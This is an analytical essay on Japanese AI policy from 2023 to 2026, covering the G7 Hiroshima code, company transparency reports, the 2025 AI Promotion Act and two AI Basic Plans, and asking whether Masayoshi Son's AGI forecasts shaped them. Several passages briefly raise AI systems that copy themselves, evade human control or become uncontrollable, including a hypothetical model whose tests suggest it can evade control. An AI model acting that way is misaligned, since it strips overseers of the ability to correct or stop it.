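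A British contribution is harder to find, because no passage in the code matches a British text as closely as the weapons and cyber entries match the American one. Britain held its summit on the risks of the most capable models at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, two days after the G7 released the code, so the summit's declaration can't have been a source. But British officials were preparing for the summit while they negotiated the code, and they may well have pressed for strong language on risk.

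### What Kishida said

Kishida described AI's dangers quite differently in Kyoto on 9 October 2023, three weeks before the code came out, when he spoke at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting. According to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Internet Governance Forum 2023* (2023), he expected generative AI to speed up the creation of new drugs and medical treatments and make operations more efficient. He promised public money for computing, for Japanese foundation models and for small firms that wanted to adopt AI. The danger he described was "sophisticated fake images and disinformation that cause social disruption", and his remedy was technology that could prove who had produced a piece of information.

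Kishida made much the same case to OECD delegates in Paris on 2 May 2024. In *Speech by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio at the Generative AI Side Event*, Kishida (2024) said that AI would help with healthcare and climate change, but that governments must also confront its "dark side", and he again gave disinformation as his example. Later that month he sent a video message to the AI summit in Seoul, the successor to the Bletchley Park summit. The summary in *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session*, from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, refers to "specific risks posed by AI" without naming any.

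Kishida didn't mention self-replication, weapons or AGI in either full speech. The danger he thought worth raising with a foreign audience was disinformation, which had been on the summit's agenda in May and was among the concerns that G7 members reported to the OECD. Both speeches were short and meant for general audiences, so the omissions don't show that he was unaware of the gravest risks in his own code.

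Japan's labour shortage is missing too. Kishida's remarks about efficiency and small firms come close to the domestic case for AI, but to foreign audiences he emphasised medicine more and, in Paris, the climate. Every country wants those benefits, but many of the countries he hoped to recruit don't have a shrinking workforce.

### The Friends Group and the company reports

In his 2024 Paris speech, Kishida launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a voluntary group of 49 countries and regions that supported the process. By March 2026 it had 66 members, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a history by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group. Companies and other organisations can join a separate Partners' Community, which had 38 members by then, including SoftBank.

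In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to design a way of monitoring whether developers were following the code. Twenty organisations tested a questionnaire that summer, and the OECD opened the final version on 7 February 2025. The OECD (2025) reported that at least 13 developers had promised to complete it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the mobile operator SoftBank Corp.

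The OECD publishes the answers without checking them. At a November 2025 event described in University of Tokyo (2026), a communications ministry official said the purpose was for companies to give users, markets and policymakers information about safety by reporting on their own efforts. The official also repeated the government's aim of making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Japanese officials, then, saw the reports as a way to build trust in AI without making it harder to develop.

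In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*, filed on 16 April 2025, SoftBank Corp. says it sorts its AI projects into four levels of risk: prohibited, high, mid and low. It bases the levels on the categories in the EU's AI Act, a list of sensitive Japanese sectors such as finance and healthcare, and a service's revenue and number of users. Executives review high-risk projects. Testers try to make the company's models produce harmful or biased answers or reveal private information. SoftBank said it had had no AI incidents and offered no rewards to people who found flaws.

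The report doesn't mention AGI, superintelligence or self-replication, although Son had said two months earlier that AGI was much less than two years away. Some of this omission is reasonable, since SoftBank Corp. has its own chief executive and the form covers risk management rather than forecasts of superintelligence. But companies are also asked to describe "emerging risks", so SoftBank Corp. could have mentioned these subjects there. On its website, it lists data bias, transparency, privacy and misinformation as AI's new challenges, which is much closer to Kishida's account of the danger than to Son's.

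In this case, the government influenced SoftBank Corp., which took its list of sensitive sectors from Japanese government guidance. The company also used the government's risk vocabulary in a report that the government had encouraged it to file.

### The process in 2026

By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. The OECD invites companies to update their reports every year. Of the seven Japanese companies that filed in April 2025, five had filed again: NTT, KDDI, NEC, Fujitsu and Rakuten. SoftBank Corp. and the AI developer Preferred Networks had not. OpenAI filed in both years. No organisation from China had filed.

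The newer reports come from a much more varied group, including the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school, which has filed twice. The OECD partly intended this variety. On 28 May 2026 it replaced the original form, which required written answers throughout, with a simpler one that includes multiple-choice questions. It wanted more small and medium-sized firms to take part, as well as businesses that use AI without developing it (OECD, 2026).

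Wider participation helps spread good habits, but it does little about the gravest risks listed in the code. A transport company, for example, is unlikely to train a model that can copy itself. Reducing those risks depends on what a handful of developers do and whether anyone can check their reports. The Center for AI and Digital Policy has criticised the process on similar grounds. In June 2025 it welcomed the reports but urged the G7 to replace voluntary promises with enforceable rules, including a duty to shut down AI systems that evade human control.

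By then the G7 had shifted its emphasis towards AI adoption. Under Canada's presidency in June 2025, the leaders issued a statement on AI for prosperity and a plan to help businesses use AI, and cited the Hiroshima process as a way to build trust. This emphasis is closer to the Japanese government's domestic case for AI than the code's list of dangers is.

### The code and the test of influence

Son's forecast came too late to be the source of most of the code. The process began in May 2023, the American risk list appeared in July, and the ministers' September draft contained ten of the eleven actions. Son gave his speech in early October. The final text came out later, so he could in theory have influenced the last changes, which added the eleventh action, on data and intellectual property. But that action is unrelated to his forecast, and the code includes neither his dates for AGI and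 ASI nor his multiples of human intelligence.

Only one addition, the phrase "training other models", resembles anything Son later argued. His reported remarks from October 2023 were about how intelligent AI would become, not about models building other models. He predicted self-improving AI in 2025 and 2026, after the officials' text.

Kishida did not credit Son either. In Kyoto, he said that talking with young researchers and AI developers that year had shown him AI's possibilities. Son might have encouraged Kishida's interest in private, but the July commitments are enough to explain the risk list.

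Seven governments and the EU negotiated the code, and Japan could accept an American sentence about self-replication without its prime minister mentioning the danger in his speeches. A warning in a joint text is therefore weak evidence of what Japanese officials believed, compared with a law or plan they wrote for their own country.

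## The AI Promotion Act of 2025

The Hiroshima code was a joint text, but Japanese officials wrote the AI Promotion Act for their own country. Son was publicly forecasting AGI within a few years at the time. The Act has 28 articles and no penalties. AGI does not appear in any of the articles, although the expert report that led to the bill had listed losing control of an AGI among the risks of AI.

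### Two reasons for a law

The government said the bill was needed because Japan was behind in building and using AI and many of its citizens were uneasy about the technology. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*, a one-page outline of the bill, cites surveys to support both claims.

| | Japan | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who use generative AI | 9% | 46% | 35% | 56% |
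| Companies that use it at work | 47% | 85% | 73% | 84% |
| People who think current rules make AI safe to use | 13% | 30% | 39% | 74% |
| People who think AI needs regulation | 77% | 67% | 65% | 56% |

The gap in investment was even wider. Private investors put about $700 million into AI in Japan in 2023, the 12th-largest amount in the world, and almost 100 times as much into AI in the United States.

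The outline makes the figures on public unease look more clear-cut than they are. Japan ranked in the middle of the 17 countries surveyed on demand for regulation, as the experts' report had already noted, but the outline shows only four of them, and Japan is the highest of those four. Japan did rank last on confidence in existing rules.

People mostly worried about everyday harms. In one survey the experts cited, 66% of 4,000 respondents wanted the government to strengthen legal measures against criminal and other misuse of AI. Others were concerned about false information and the security of customer data. None of the answers reproduced in the report were about machines more intelligent than people.

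The government's remedy was to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, while reassuring the public. The slogan came from the ruling LDP, whose policy paper *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (April 2024) is subtitled "Towards the world's most AI-friendly country". Masaaki Taira, the digital minister, used nearly the same words when the experts settled their report on 4 February 2025. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, he said that Japan would get there by minimising risk and maximising benefit, and that this basic stance would not change.

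### AGI in the experts' report

The AI Institutional Study Group, which wrote the report, began work in August 2024 under the AI Strategic Council, an existing advisory panel. Its members included lawyers, academics, a consumer adviser, the head of Japan's AISI, and employees of Fujitsu, NEC and the telecom company NTT. They took evidence from 15 organisations and individuals, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, the city of Kobe and a parcel delivery company, but not from SoftBank.

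The interim report, which the Cabinet Office published, refers to AGI in two places. In a short account of recent progress, the group wrote that some people expect AI to become able to do a variety of tasks as well as a person. It gave no date and did not say whether it shared that opinion.

The second reference is in a table of 14 risks, which gives an example of each and the main laws that apply to it. Fraud with a cloned voice comes under the criminal code, and an accident caused by a self-driving car comes under the road vehicle law. For the case of somebody who becomes absorbed in conversations with an AI and commits suicide, the group lists the Basic Act on Suicide Prevention. The last row is the "concern that AGI will become uncontrollable", with social disorder as the result. It is the only row where the entry for applicable laws is "none" (*nashi*).

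The group proposed nothing specific to fill this gap. It held that regulation should generally cover only problems that businesses could not be expected to solve voluntarily. For new risks to life, society or national security, it wanted the government to study real cases before considering whether rules were necessary. It left the risk of AI being used in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to the ministries responsible for security.

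One other passage comes close to discussing control. The group thought that large numbers of connected AI systems might one day support society, and that unexpected behaviour by those systems could throw all of society into confusion. This would not require AGI, since ordinary programs can also fail together. The group wrote only that it was important to deal with the risk appropriately.

The group also considered how other governments identify the most capable models. The EU places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, including evaluating the models and reporting incidents. An American order of 2023, which the new administration revoked in January 2025, had required developers to report to the government if a model took more than 10²⁶. The group pointed out that developers were now making strong models that did not depend on scale, and said that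 the choice of criteria needed more thought. This is a reasonable objection to a fixed threshold, but the group suggested no other test, so the officials drafting the bill had no ready-made way to identify the most capable models.

### Why the experts wanted a light law

The group saw advantages in both binding law and voluntary guidelines. Penalties make rules easier to enforce, but legislators need time to define exactly what they are forbidding, and the law may hold back the industry. Officials can revise guidelines quickly but have to rely on companies to follow them. The group recommended combining the two, with existing laws dealing with most harms. Japanese courts and police already had some experience of applying these laws to AI, and the report describes criminal cases against people who had put celebrities' faces into sexual videos, written a computer virus with generative AI, or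 used an AI-made female character to swindle people.

The group's most unusual argument against strict regulation was that Japanese companies take compliance so seriously that a new rule might make them hesitate to develop even products the rule allowed. If that is right, the same regulation would reduce innovation more in Japan than in a country with less cautious companies. The group offered no measurements and said only that people generally believe Japanese companies have this attitude.

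Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, also connects Japan's preference for voluntary rules with its culture and society. Timing probably mattered as well. Habuka (2025), in *Japan Shifting AI Strategy*, recalls that major regulation seemed imminent in the leading developed economies in early 2024, and reads the interim report as a significant change of course for Japan. The American order was no longer in force by the time the group finished its work.

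Two of the group's goals still needed a statute. It wanted a central body with clear authority to ask every ministry for help. It also wanted companies, including foreign ones, to give the government information about their AI, and it doubted that purely voluntary requests would be enough. These goals explain much of what the Act added to Japanese law.

### From the report to the bill

Officials were drafting the bill before the group finished. The Cabinet Office prepared an article-by-article explanation in January 2025 for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which checks the legal quality of government bills. The document's first ten articles, from the purpose and definition to the duties of businesses and citizens, cover the same subjects in the same order as the Act's first ten.

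The Cabinet Office received 4,557 public comments on the draft report between 27 December and 23 January. Of these, 4,217 came from 1,868 individuals and the rest from 38 organisations, including associations of newspapers, record companies and animators. The group amended its draft afterwards, but the commenters had little chance to change the basic design of the law, because officials were already explaining it to the Bureau.

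The cabinet sent the bill to the Diet on 28 February, according to the chronology in Fukuoka (2025), *AI新法を読み解く*, a guide by a lawyer who had sat on the study group. The AI Strategic Council's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025) records that in June Minoru Kiuchi, the minister responsible, told the council that the government had based the bill on the council's February report. Kiuchi thus explicitly credited the experts, which is the kind of evidence used in the test of influence.

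The experts had one close connection to SoftBank. Yutaka Matsuo, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired both the study group and the Strategic Council and had been an outside director of SoftBank Group since 2019. He lists all three posts in the biography that opens Matsuo (2025), *AIの最新動向とエコシステムの展開*, a set of slides for a communications ministry meeting. An outside director sits on a company's board without working for it, so Matsuo would have had regular opportunities to hear Son's views.

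The report shows little sign of those views, though. The group defined AGI as human-level AI and did not use Son's tenfold figure. It left out superintelligence, Son's main interest, and gave no dates. Matsuo also leads an AI laboratory and would have known about AGI without Son's help. Son's meeting with Ishiba on 3 February 2025 cannot explain the bill's structure either, because officials had settled it in January.

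### What the Act provides

Under Article 1, the Act's purpose is to improve citizens' lives and develop the national economy. To that end, the government is to promote AI research and use in a coordinated way. Article 2 defines AI by its function and includes the information systems that use it. The definition sets no level of ability, so a superintelligence would fall under the same provisions as a translation program.

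Article 3 begins by tying AI policy to two older laws, on science and on digital society. It then sets out four principles, in Japanese Law Translation's English text:

1. Japan should keep the ability to research and develop AI and make its AI industries more competitive, because AI makes government and business more efficient, creates new industries and matters to national security.
2. The government should promote AI as a whole, from basic research to everyday use.
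3. Because misuse could lead to crime, leaks of personal information, copyright infringement and other harm to citizens, the government should take measures such as ensuring transparency.
4. Japan should pursue AI through international cooperation and try to lead it.

The first principle bases its economic case for AI on efficiency and competition with other countries. The Act doesn't mention the labour shortage, which officials often discuss elsewhere, though the two arguments are compatible because an efficient office might need fewer workers. The Act includes national security as a reason for Japan to have its own AI, but doesn't treat powerful AI as a threat to that security.

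People were already suffering the harms in the third principle in 2025, but "other issues" could include worse ones. Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines in line with international norms, which in practice means the Hiroshima documents. The Act itself does not list the dangers in the Hiroshima code, including models that copy themselves, but they could enter Japanese policy through these guidelines.

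Articles 4 to 8 set duties for nearly everyone. The national government must make and carry out AI policy and use AI in its own offices. Local governments are to adopt measures that suit their areas. Research institutes should spread their results and train specialists, and citizens should try to understand AI better. Under Article 7, businesses that develop, sell or use AI should try to use it to become more efficient and "must cooperate" with government measures.

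Lawyers describe the duty to cooperate in different ways. *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, an American policy group, calls it a non-binding duty to make reasonable efforts. The official translation uses the language of effort only for the use of AI and words cooperation as an obligation. The distinction matters little in practice for a company that refuses, because the Act has no penalty for breaking either duty.

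Article 16 gives the government the power to investigate. The government is to collect information on AI trends in Japan and abroad, analyse cases in which improper AI research or use has violated citizens' rights, and consider how to respond. It can then give guidance and advice to developers, businesses and others, or "take other necessary measures". FPF notes Japanese news reports that officials would probably be able to name companies responsible for serious violations. The Act does not expressly provide for this, but bad publicity could still harm a Japanese company that depends on its reputation.

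The analysis of cases starts from harm that has already occurred. This works for fraud or discrimination, where officials can learn from the first cases and protect others, but it works badly for the loss of control in the last row of the experts' table, because people might not be able to recover from the first case. Officials could still study that danger in advance under the power to follow trends, but the article does not require them to.

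The later chapters create the AI Basic Plan and the AI Strategic Headquarters, which coordinates the ministries' work on AI. Article 25 lets the Headquarters request documents, opinions and explanations from ministries, local governments and public corporations. When it finds a particular need, it can ask anyone else to cooperate. The supplementary provisions require the government to review the law in light of international trends and social change, but set no deadline.

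### The debates and resolutions in the Diet

The bill had broad support. In the lower house's Cabinet Committee, the LDP and its coalition partner Komeito voted for it, as did two opposition parties, the Constitutional Democrats and Nippon Ishin no Kai. The Communists and Reiwa Shinsengumi, a small left-wing party, voted against it. Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Shiokawa calls for banning military use of AI* (2025) dates the vote to 18 April and reports that Tetsuya Shiokawa, a Communist member, wanted to ban military use of AI.

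His colleague Satoshi Inoue made the same demand in the upper house's committee on 27 May and cited a February speech by the head of Japan's ground forces. The full upper house passed the bill the next day over the objections of the same two parties, according to Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Inoue calls for ban on military use of AI* (2025). The Communists were asking to limit one use of AI, regardless of how capable the system was. A ban on autonomous weapons would reduce some grave dangers but would not restrict a commercial developer trying to build superintelligence.

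Each committee also adopted a supplementary resolution (*futai ketsugi*), a list of requests about how the government should apply the law. Such resolutions have no legal force, but they show what legislators from several parties thought the bill lacked. The copy of the lower house's resolution that the Cabinet Office circulated is dated 24 April and has 15 items. The upper house's resolution is dated 27 May and has 20. Neither mentions AGI, superintelligence or loss of control.

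The first item of each resolution comes closest to a warning about superintelligence. In it, the committees asked the government to promote research on AI alignment, which they defined as making AI act in accordance with human ethics, values and purposes. Researchers who fear losing control of superintelligence regard alignment as the central problem. But the term also covers ordinary work such as stopping a chatbot from insulting its users, and the committees placed the request beside a general statement on human dignity, so the request is hard to read as a warning about superintelligence.

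On enforcement, the lower house asked the government to consider effective measures against businesses that ignored its advice on matters that might create serious risks. The upper house made a similar request but dropped the condition about serious risks and added overseas businesses. The study group had recommended that the rules clearly cover foreign companies because they supply most of the generative AI used in Japan, but no article of the Act mentions them.

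Both committees also asked the government to consider regulation if new risks emerged that existing laws and guidelines could not handle. The strictness of the rules was to depend on the size of the risk. The study group said no existing law applied to an uncontrollable AGI, so the request would cover that danger if officials concluded that it had emerged. The committees didn't say what evidence would be enough to conclude this.

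The upper house was more worried about jobs than the lower house. In the version published by the Cabinet Office, the upper house committee noted fears that AI would replace jobs and widen economic inequality, and asked the government to study the effects and support retraining. It also warned that greater efficiency in public services and business must not lead to careless staff cuts. These worries fit clerical work, where Japan has a surplus of workers, better than the wider labour market, where it has a shortage.

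### The argument over penalties

The Act's light regulation suited the government's economic aim fairly well. If companies were slow to adopt AI because they were cautious, new penalties might have made them slower. Guidelines could describe good practice without making each mistake an offence. Other laws already covered most of the immediate dangers, so a second set of penalties would have added legal work without necessarily preventing more harm.

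Even the economic argument has weaknesses. Japan had no law specific to AI while it was falling behind, so strict AI regulation can't have been the cause. FPF points out that data, computing power and skilled people also affect where companies invest. If public distrust was holding back adoption, as the government argued, a law without penalties was a doubtful way to overcome it, especially since people were asking for stronger legal measures against misuse.

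South Korea's AI law, passed in December 2024, falls between Japan's and the EU's in strictness. It places duties on businesses whose systems have a high impact in fields such as healthcare and energy. FPF gives the maximum fine as 30 million won, or about $21,000, compared with as much as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover in the EU. The Korean fine would have little effect on a large developer. The more important difference from Japan is that Korean officials can order a company to correct a violation.

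The gap matters most for the most capable models. Suppose a foreign company offers a new model in Japan, and the company's tests suggest that the model can evade human control. Japanese officials could ask for the test results, and Article 7 would oblige the company to cooperate if the article applies to businesses abroad. AISI could examine the model if the company provided access. Officials could advise the company to withdraw the model. If the company refused and had broken no other law, the Act would give officials no power to fine it or order the model off the market.

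Few such models come from Japan, and Japanese penalties would have little effect on how an American company trains its systems. This is only a partial defence of the Act, because a government can still set conditions for selling a product to its citizens, as the EU does. A stronger defence is that there was no agreed test for dangerous capability in early 2025, and a law built around a poor one might have burdened harmless models and missed dangerous ones. The Diet could have left the test to later regulations, but it would still have had to give officials the power to enforce them.

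As AI improves, the cabinet can change the Basic Plan without going back to the Diet, and officials can rewrite guidelines even more easily. But binding orders and fines would need new legislation, and the government did not begin work on revising the Act until 2026.

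## The AI Basic Plans and the government's picture of 2040

The cabinet adopted Japan's first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025 and replaced it with a second on 14 July 2026. Between the two, on 1 June, Son moved his public date for superintelligence from 2034 to 2028. Neither plan mentions AGI or superintelligence, although much else changed from the first to the second.

### Why the cabinet replaced the plan so soon

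The AI Strategic Headquarters approved the December plan at a ten-minute meeting on 19 December. Ministers changed nothing in the draft, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes. Yoshimasa Hayashi, the internal affairs minister, told the meeting that AI would raise productivity and ease the labour shortage, but that Japan had to avoid relying too much on foreign generative AI.

At the same meeting Takaichi told Kimi Onoda, the AI minister, to expand the plan by the following summer with investment targets, regulatory reform, training, a data strategy and a roadmap for public and private investment. Five working groups of experts met in February and March, and the Cabinet Office collected their interim conclusions in a discussion paper in April 2026. That paper already contains most of the July plan's new ideas, including its two priority technologies and the phrase "AI sovereignty", so those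 ideas can't have come from a forecast that Son first made public in June.

### Slogans, problems and priorities

The December plan, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), had the slogan "Japan Rebooted" through "Trustworthy AI" in its official English version. The July plan, *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), has the subtitle "Japan AI Transformation; A Stronger Nation. Greater Prosperity." It still refers throughout to trustworthy AI, meaning the reliable AI that Japan should build and use, and to the aim of becoming the most AI-friendly country in the world. Both plans group their policies under the same four headings: using AI, creating it, making it more trustworthy and working alongside it.

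The problems AI is supposed to solve did not change either. The opening chapter of each plan names population decline, insufficient domestic investment and stagnant wages in one sentence. The Cabinet Office's July slides give figures for these problems and for the relief officials expect from AI.

| Problem | The past 30 years | What officials expect from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Population decline | Working-age population outside Tokyo down by about a fifth, or 15 million people | 17.2% fewer working hours, equal to about 12 million workers |
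| Insufficient investment | Business investment flat at ¥80 to ¥90 trillion a year | Yearly data-centre investment up from ¥0.4 trillion in 2024 to ¥1.2 trillion in 2029 |
| Stagnant wages | Real wages per person up about 3%, compared with about 50% in the United States | Labour productivity up 1.3% a year, helping real wages to grow by about 1% a year |

Some of these remedies are small compared with the problem. An extra ¥0.8 trillion a year for data centres is about 1% of business investment, which would hardly end three decades of stagnation. Data centres are only one kind of AI investment, though. Higher productivity would let employers afford higher wages, but they may not choose to pay them.

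In December the government saw Japan's best chances in physical AI, which acts in the world through robots and vehicles, and in AI for scientific research. In July it made vertical AI, which is built for one field of work, central to the strategy, alongside physical AI. Developers make a vertical AI by training a general model further on an industry's data, or connecting it to that data, and then fitting it into the way people in the industry work. The Cabinet Office's example is a corporate lending system from the bank MUFG and the Tokyo startup Sakana AI. It drafts internal approval papers, does the initial analysis of a borrower and runs financial simulations. The two companies are testing it on real loans.

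The government expects vertical AI to come first and to help physical AI develop. As people use a vertical system, it gathers data on how they work, including their unwritten know-how, and robots can later act on that data. On 10 July the Headquarters discussed an interim strategy that selected 19 fields for support, including drug development and police work. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Support Vertical AI in 19 Strategic Fields* (2026) gives the aims as easing labour shortages and strengthening national power.

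The lending system would mostly reduce office work, though, and Japan has more clerks than clerical jobs. Both plans include retraining for what officials call "Advanced Essential Workers", people in essential jobs who use digital tools to earn more than such jobs pay now. This retraining is the closest either plan comes to explaining how clerks might move into care work or construction.

The December plan defines "AI transformation", or AX, in an item about companies and mentions it nowhere else. By July the government wanted every organisation, including ministries, to redesign its decisions and procedures on the assumption that AI is used throughout, and it intended to redesign regulations in the same way.

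### Counting the words

The table below shows how often seven terms appear in the Japanese drafts of 19 December (Cabinet Office) and 10 July (Cabinet Office), and in the official English translations of the texts the cabinet adopted. The counts cover each document through its last page.

| Term | December, Japanese | December, English | July, Japanese | July, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
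| Superintelligence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Labour shortage (*hitode busoku*) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Productivity (*seisansei*) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| High-performance AI (*kōseinō AI*) | 0 | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| Agentic AI | 0 | 0 | 23 | 23 |
| AI sovereignty | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The counts of zero for AGI include both the abbreviation "AGI" and the Japanese term. The July draft uses the word *han'yō* ("general-purpose") once, but only to describe off-the-shelf AI products that do not suit a particular workplace.

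Labour shortages take up little of either plan, although officials often use them to explain why Japan needs AI. The Japanese drafts mention them twice in 15 pages in December and three times in 21 pages in July, so the rate barely changed. An earlier December draft from the Cabinet Office mentions the shortage only once, in a list of uses for AI, and officials later added the reference in the opening chapter. Productivity appears three times in the July draft, including once in the name of a tax incentive and once in a footnote. National strength (*kokuryoku*) appears as often as the labour shortage in both Japanese drafts.

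Counting single words misses related terms such as "population decline", which appears twice in each plan and makes much the same point as "labour shortage". The translations can also mislead. Both plans use the same military phrase for a counter-attack, *hanten kōsei*, in Japanese, but the English has "strategic offensive" in December and "recovery push" in July. More seriously, the Japanese list of risks in December includes insecurity about jobs and the economy, which the English omits, so someone comparing only the English lists would wrongly think that officials first recognised the danger to jobs in 2026.

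References to agentic AI and high-performance AI increased the most. Four of the nine Japanese references to high-performance AI are about using it to defend against hackers, mostly by finding weaknesses in software. The other five are about evaluating the models, governing them or dealing with their risks. (Both English totals include one reference to powerful AI chips, which the Japanese drafts word slightly differently.) According to Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026), officials revised the plan with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. That is a more specific origin for the new term than any forecast of superintelligence.

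### Agents, "AI creating AI" and AI sovereignty

The Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan* (2026) begins with the need to adapt to the rise of agentic AI. The December plan mentioned AI agents three times, as programs that could carry out business tasks by themselves. By July, officials were describing a system that makes a plan to reach a goal, then repeatedly acts on it, checks the result and revises the plan. They wrote that AI was turning from a tool for drafting documents into something that could make decisions for organisations and carry them out. The July slides add that several agents may work together on one complex goal.

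The government also wrote that AI coding had made "AI creating AI" possible. This is the closest either plan comes to Son's argument in June that models had begun to design their successors. The government did not predict, as Son did, that each model would build a better one, and it gave no date.

The observation was also common by then. OpenAI had already described how a coding model helped develop itself, and the April discussion paper noted that coding with AI was rapidly changing the demand for software engineers. Officials could therefore have learned everything in the phrase from sources other than Son.

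"AI sovereignty" is the ability to choose and run the AI that Japan needs without depending too heavily on any one country or company. In December the government wrote more briefly about state sovereignty and not relying entirely on other countries. The July version covers everything from minerals to software. Officials want to run several models side by side so work can continue if a supplier cuts Japan off, and they want other countries to depend on Japanese chipmaking equipment, materials and industrial data. Their working example is GENAI, a platform that gives 180,000 government employees access to generative AI.

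Using several suppliers protects Japan only while several models are good enough for the job. If only one developer had a superintelligence, switching to another supplier would mean giving up most of what the system could do. The government does not discuss that possibility, and its policy makes most sense if the best models stay fairly close in capability.

The lists of risks changed with the technology. In December officials listed false answers, discrimination, crime, overdependence, disinformation and cyberattacks. In July they added chains of malfunctions that cause large-scale failures, confusion over who is responsible for an agent's decisions, and cyberattacks that an agent plans and carries out by itself. They also added terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons to the crimes the police should prepare for. Neither list includes people losing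 control of AI, although the 2025 study group had included an uncontrollable AGI in its table of risks.

### What the experts said about AGI

The experts who prepared the July plan did discuss AGI. The April discussion paper summarises remarks from the working groups without naming the speakers. In the group on industry and investment, one member said that models would not soon reach anything like AGI and that the extreme acceleration of the past few years would not continue. The member argued that no model, however good, could solve each industry's problems without a great deal of custom work.

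This remark helps explain the choice of vertical AI. Another in the same list is that Japan has little chance of winning on the same terms against countries that are years ahead in general models and have vastly larger budgets. If general models are about to level off, Japan can leave most of the expense of building them to others and make its money from custom work. But if they keep improving until they can learn a job from a manual and a few days of practice, much of the custom work will lose its value. Some of the data would probably remain useful, because models could not otherwise get the knowledge that shipyard workers, for example, have never written down.

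One participant recommended that Japan hedge by pursuing several approaches at once, including language models with new architectures. This would be like holding a mahjong hand that can win on two, three or four different tiles.

The remark did not require anyone to act, and its prediction of slower progress soon looked doubtful. By July the government was writing that the situation in AI had "once again changed significantly" in six months, but it kept the vertical strategy. The strategy may still be sound, but the prediction now gives it less support.

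AGI came up again in the discussion of data, this time as a reason for haste. Many Japanese companies keep their records in a patchwork of old systems. One member said that with talk of AGI and physical AI moving at tremendous speed, trying again to tidy those systems would be like stepping into a swamp. The July plan encourages companies to start using their data before they have fully organised it. The working group gave a more ordinary reason for this in its conclusions, that generative AI can cope with untidy data.

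The group on human abilities discussed the singularity, the supposed point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. Its draft contrasts the singularity with "plurality", meaning that many different people contribute in their own ways. Officials dropped the singularity from the July plan but kept plurality in an item about working life.

The same group considered what would happen if AI produced work far beyond any individual's ability. It worried that people might lose their sense of purpose, but took some comfort in people still playing Othello although computers beat the human champions. It also noted that an AI could become so accurate that people could no longer check it, or that a manager might believe the AI over the employee who was supposed to check it. The group looked for answers mainly in education and human judgement, and in the July plan these answers became policies for strengthening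 "human agency".

Twelve members attended the full expert panel on 26 June, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes. They included people from Sony, NEC, Sakana AI and the AI company ABEJA, but no one representing SoftBank. However, Matsuo, who chaired the meeting, listed a SoftBank Group directorship in his 2025 biography.

### The study behind the labour-saving estimate

The official figure of 17.2% fewer working hours comes from a report that Mizuho Research & Technologies published on 29 January 2025, *ＡＩ利活用がもたらす日本経済への影響* ("The effects of AI use on the Japanese economy"). The estimate includes robots and self-driving vehicles, which few workplaces have yet, and a good part of the saving may depend on them. The Cabinet Office's slide gives no year for the saving.

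Japan has about 69 million people in work, and 17.2% of 69 million is 11.9 million, so the "equivalent of 12 million workers" is the saved hours expressed as people. It does not mean that 12 million people will become available for other jobs. If AI saved everybody the same share of a five-day week, each person would gain a little less than one day. It would take about six such people to free the equivalent of one full-time worker, and an employer couldn't combine their spare hours into one person to send to a building site.

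Employers might also use the saved time to produce more or shorten the working week. Both would be welcome, but neither would free up workers for other companies.

The estimate may be too low because Mizuho published it almost a year before the first Basic Plan, and about 18 months before the government wrote that agents were changing what AI could do. The Cabinet Office nevertheless prints it beside a statement that agentic and physical AI will help solve the labour shortage.

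Doing the same work in 17.2% fewer hours means producing about 21% more per hour, since 1 ÷ 0.828 is 1.208. The slide also gives a labour productivity gain of 1.3% a year, and at that rate a 21% improvement takes between 14 and 15 years. If the two figures describe the same change, the estimate is for about 2040.

### The official numbers for 2040

Neither Basic Plan sets a numerical target for how many people should use AI. In December 2025 the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak reported a goal of 80% in *Japan aims for 80% public AI adoption in new national strategy* (2025), but the number is not in the text the cabinet adopted. In July the government wrote that it wanted almost all citizens to use AI routinely, but it set no date. The government promises suitable benchmarks in both plans but doesn't specify any.

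In the spring, a member of the working group on investment complained that nobody had calculated how much additional investment Japan needed. The member suggested that officials first estimate how much productivity and GDP would rise if every company used AI as well as the good examples already did, and then decide how much to spend.

A footnote in the July plan cites a joint meeting of two government councils, on economic policy and growth strategy, on 24 June 2026. The councils projected that faster adoption of AI would raise the growth rate of Japan's total factor productivity by 0.2 percentage points. Total factor productivity rises when a country produces more with the same workers, hours and equipment.

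The footnote also gives expected public and private investment up to the 2040 fiscal year: ¥23.1 trillion in vertical AI, ¥10.5 trillion in physical AI (especially robots), and ¥68 trillion in the semiconductors at the core of machines that sense and act. In the official English version, all three sums seem to be for semiconductors, but the Japanese is clear. The total is ¥101.6 trillion, two-thirds of it for chips. If companies and the government spread the money evenly over 15 years, it would be almost ¥7 trillion a year, or about 8% of current business investment. That would raise Japan's weak investment far more than what the slides forecast for data centres.

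The government's growth roadmap for 2040 has two larger headline numbers that are not in the Basic Plan, about ¥370 trillion of investment and 10 million AI robots. Ten million robots would be about one for every seven people of working age today. To reach that number in 14 years, Japan would have to add about 700,000 a year on average.

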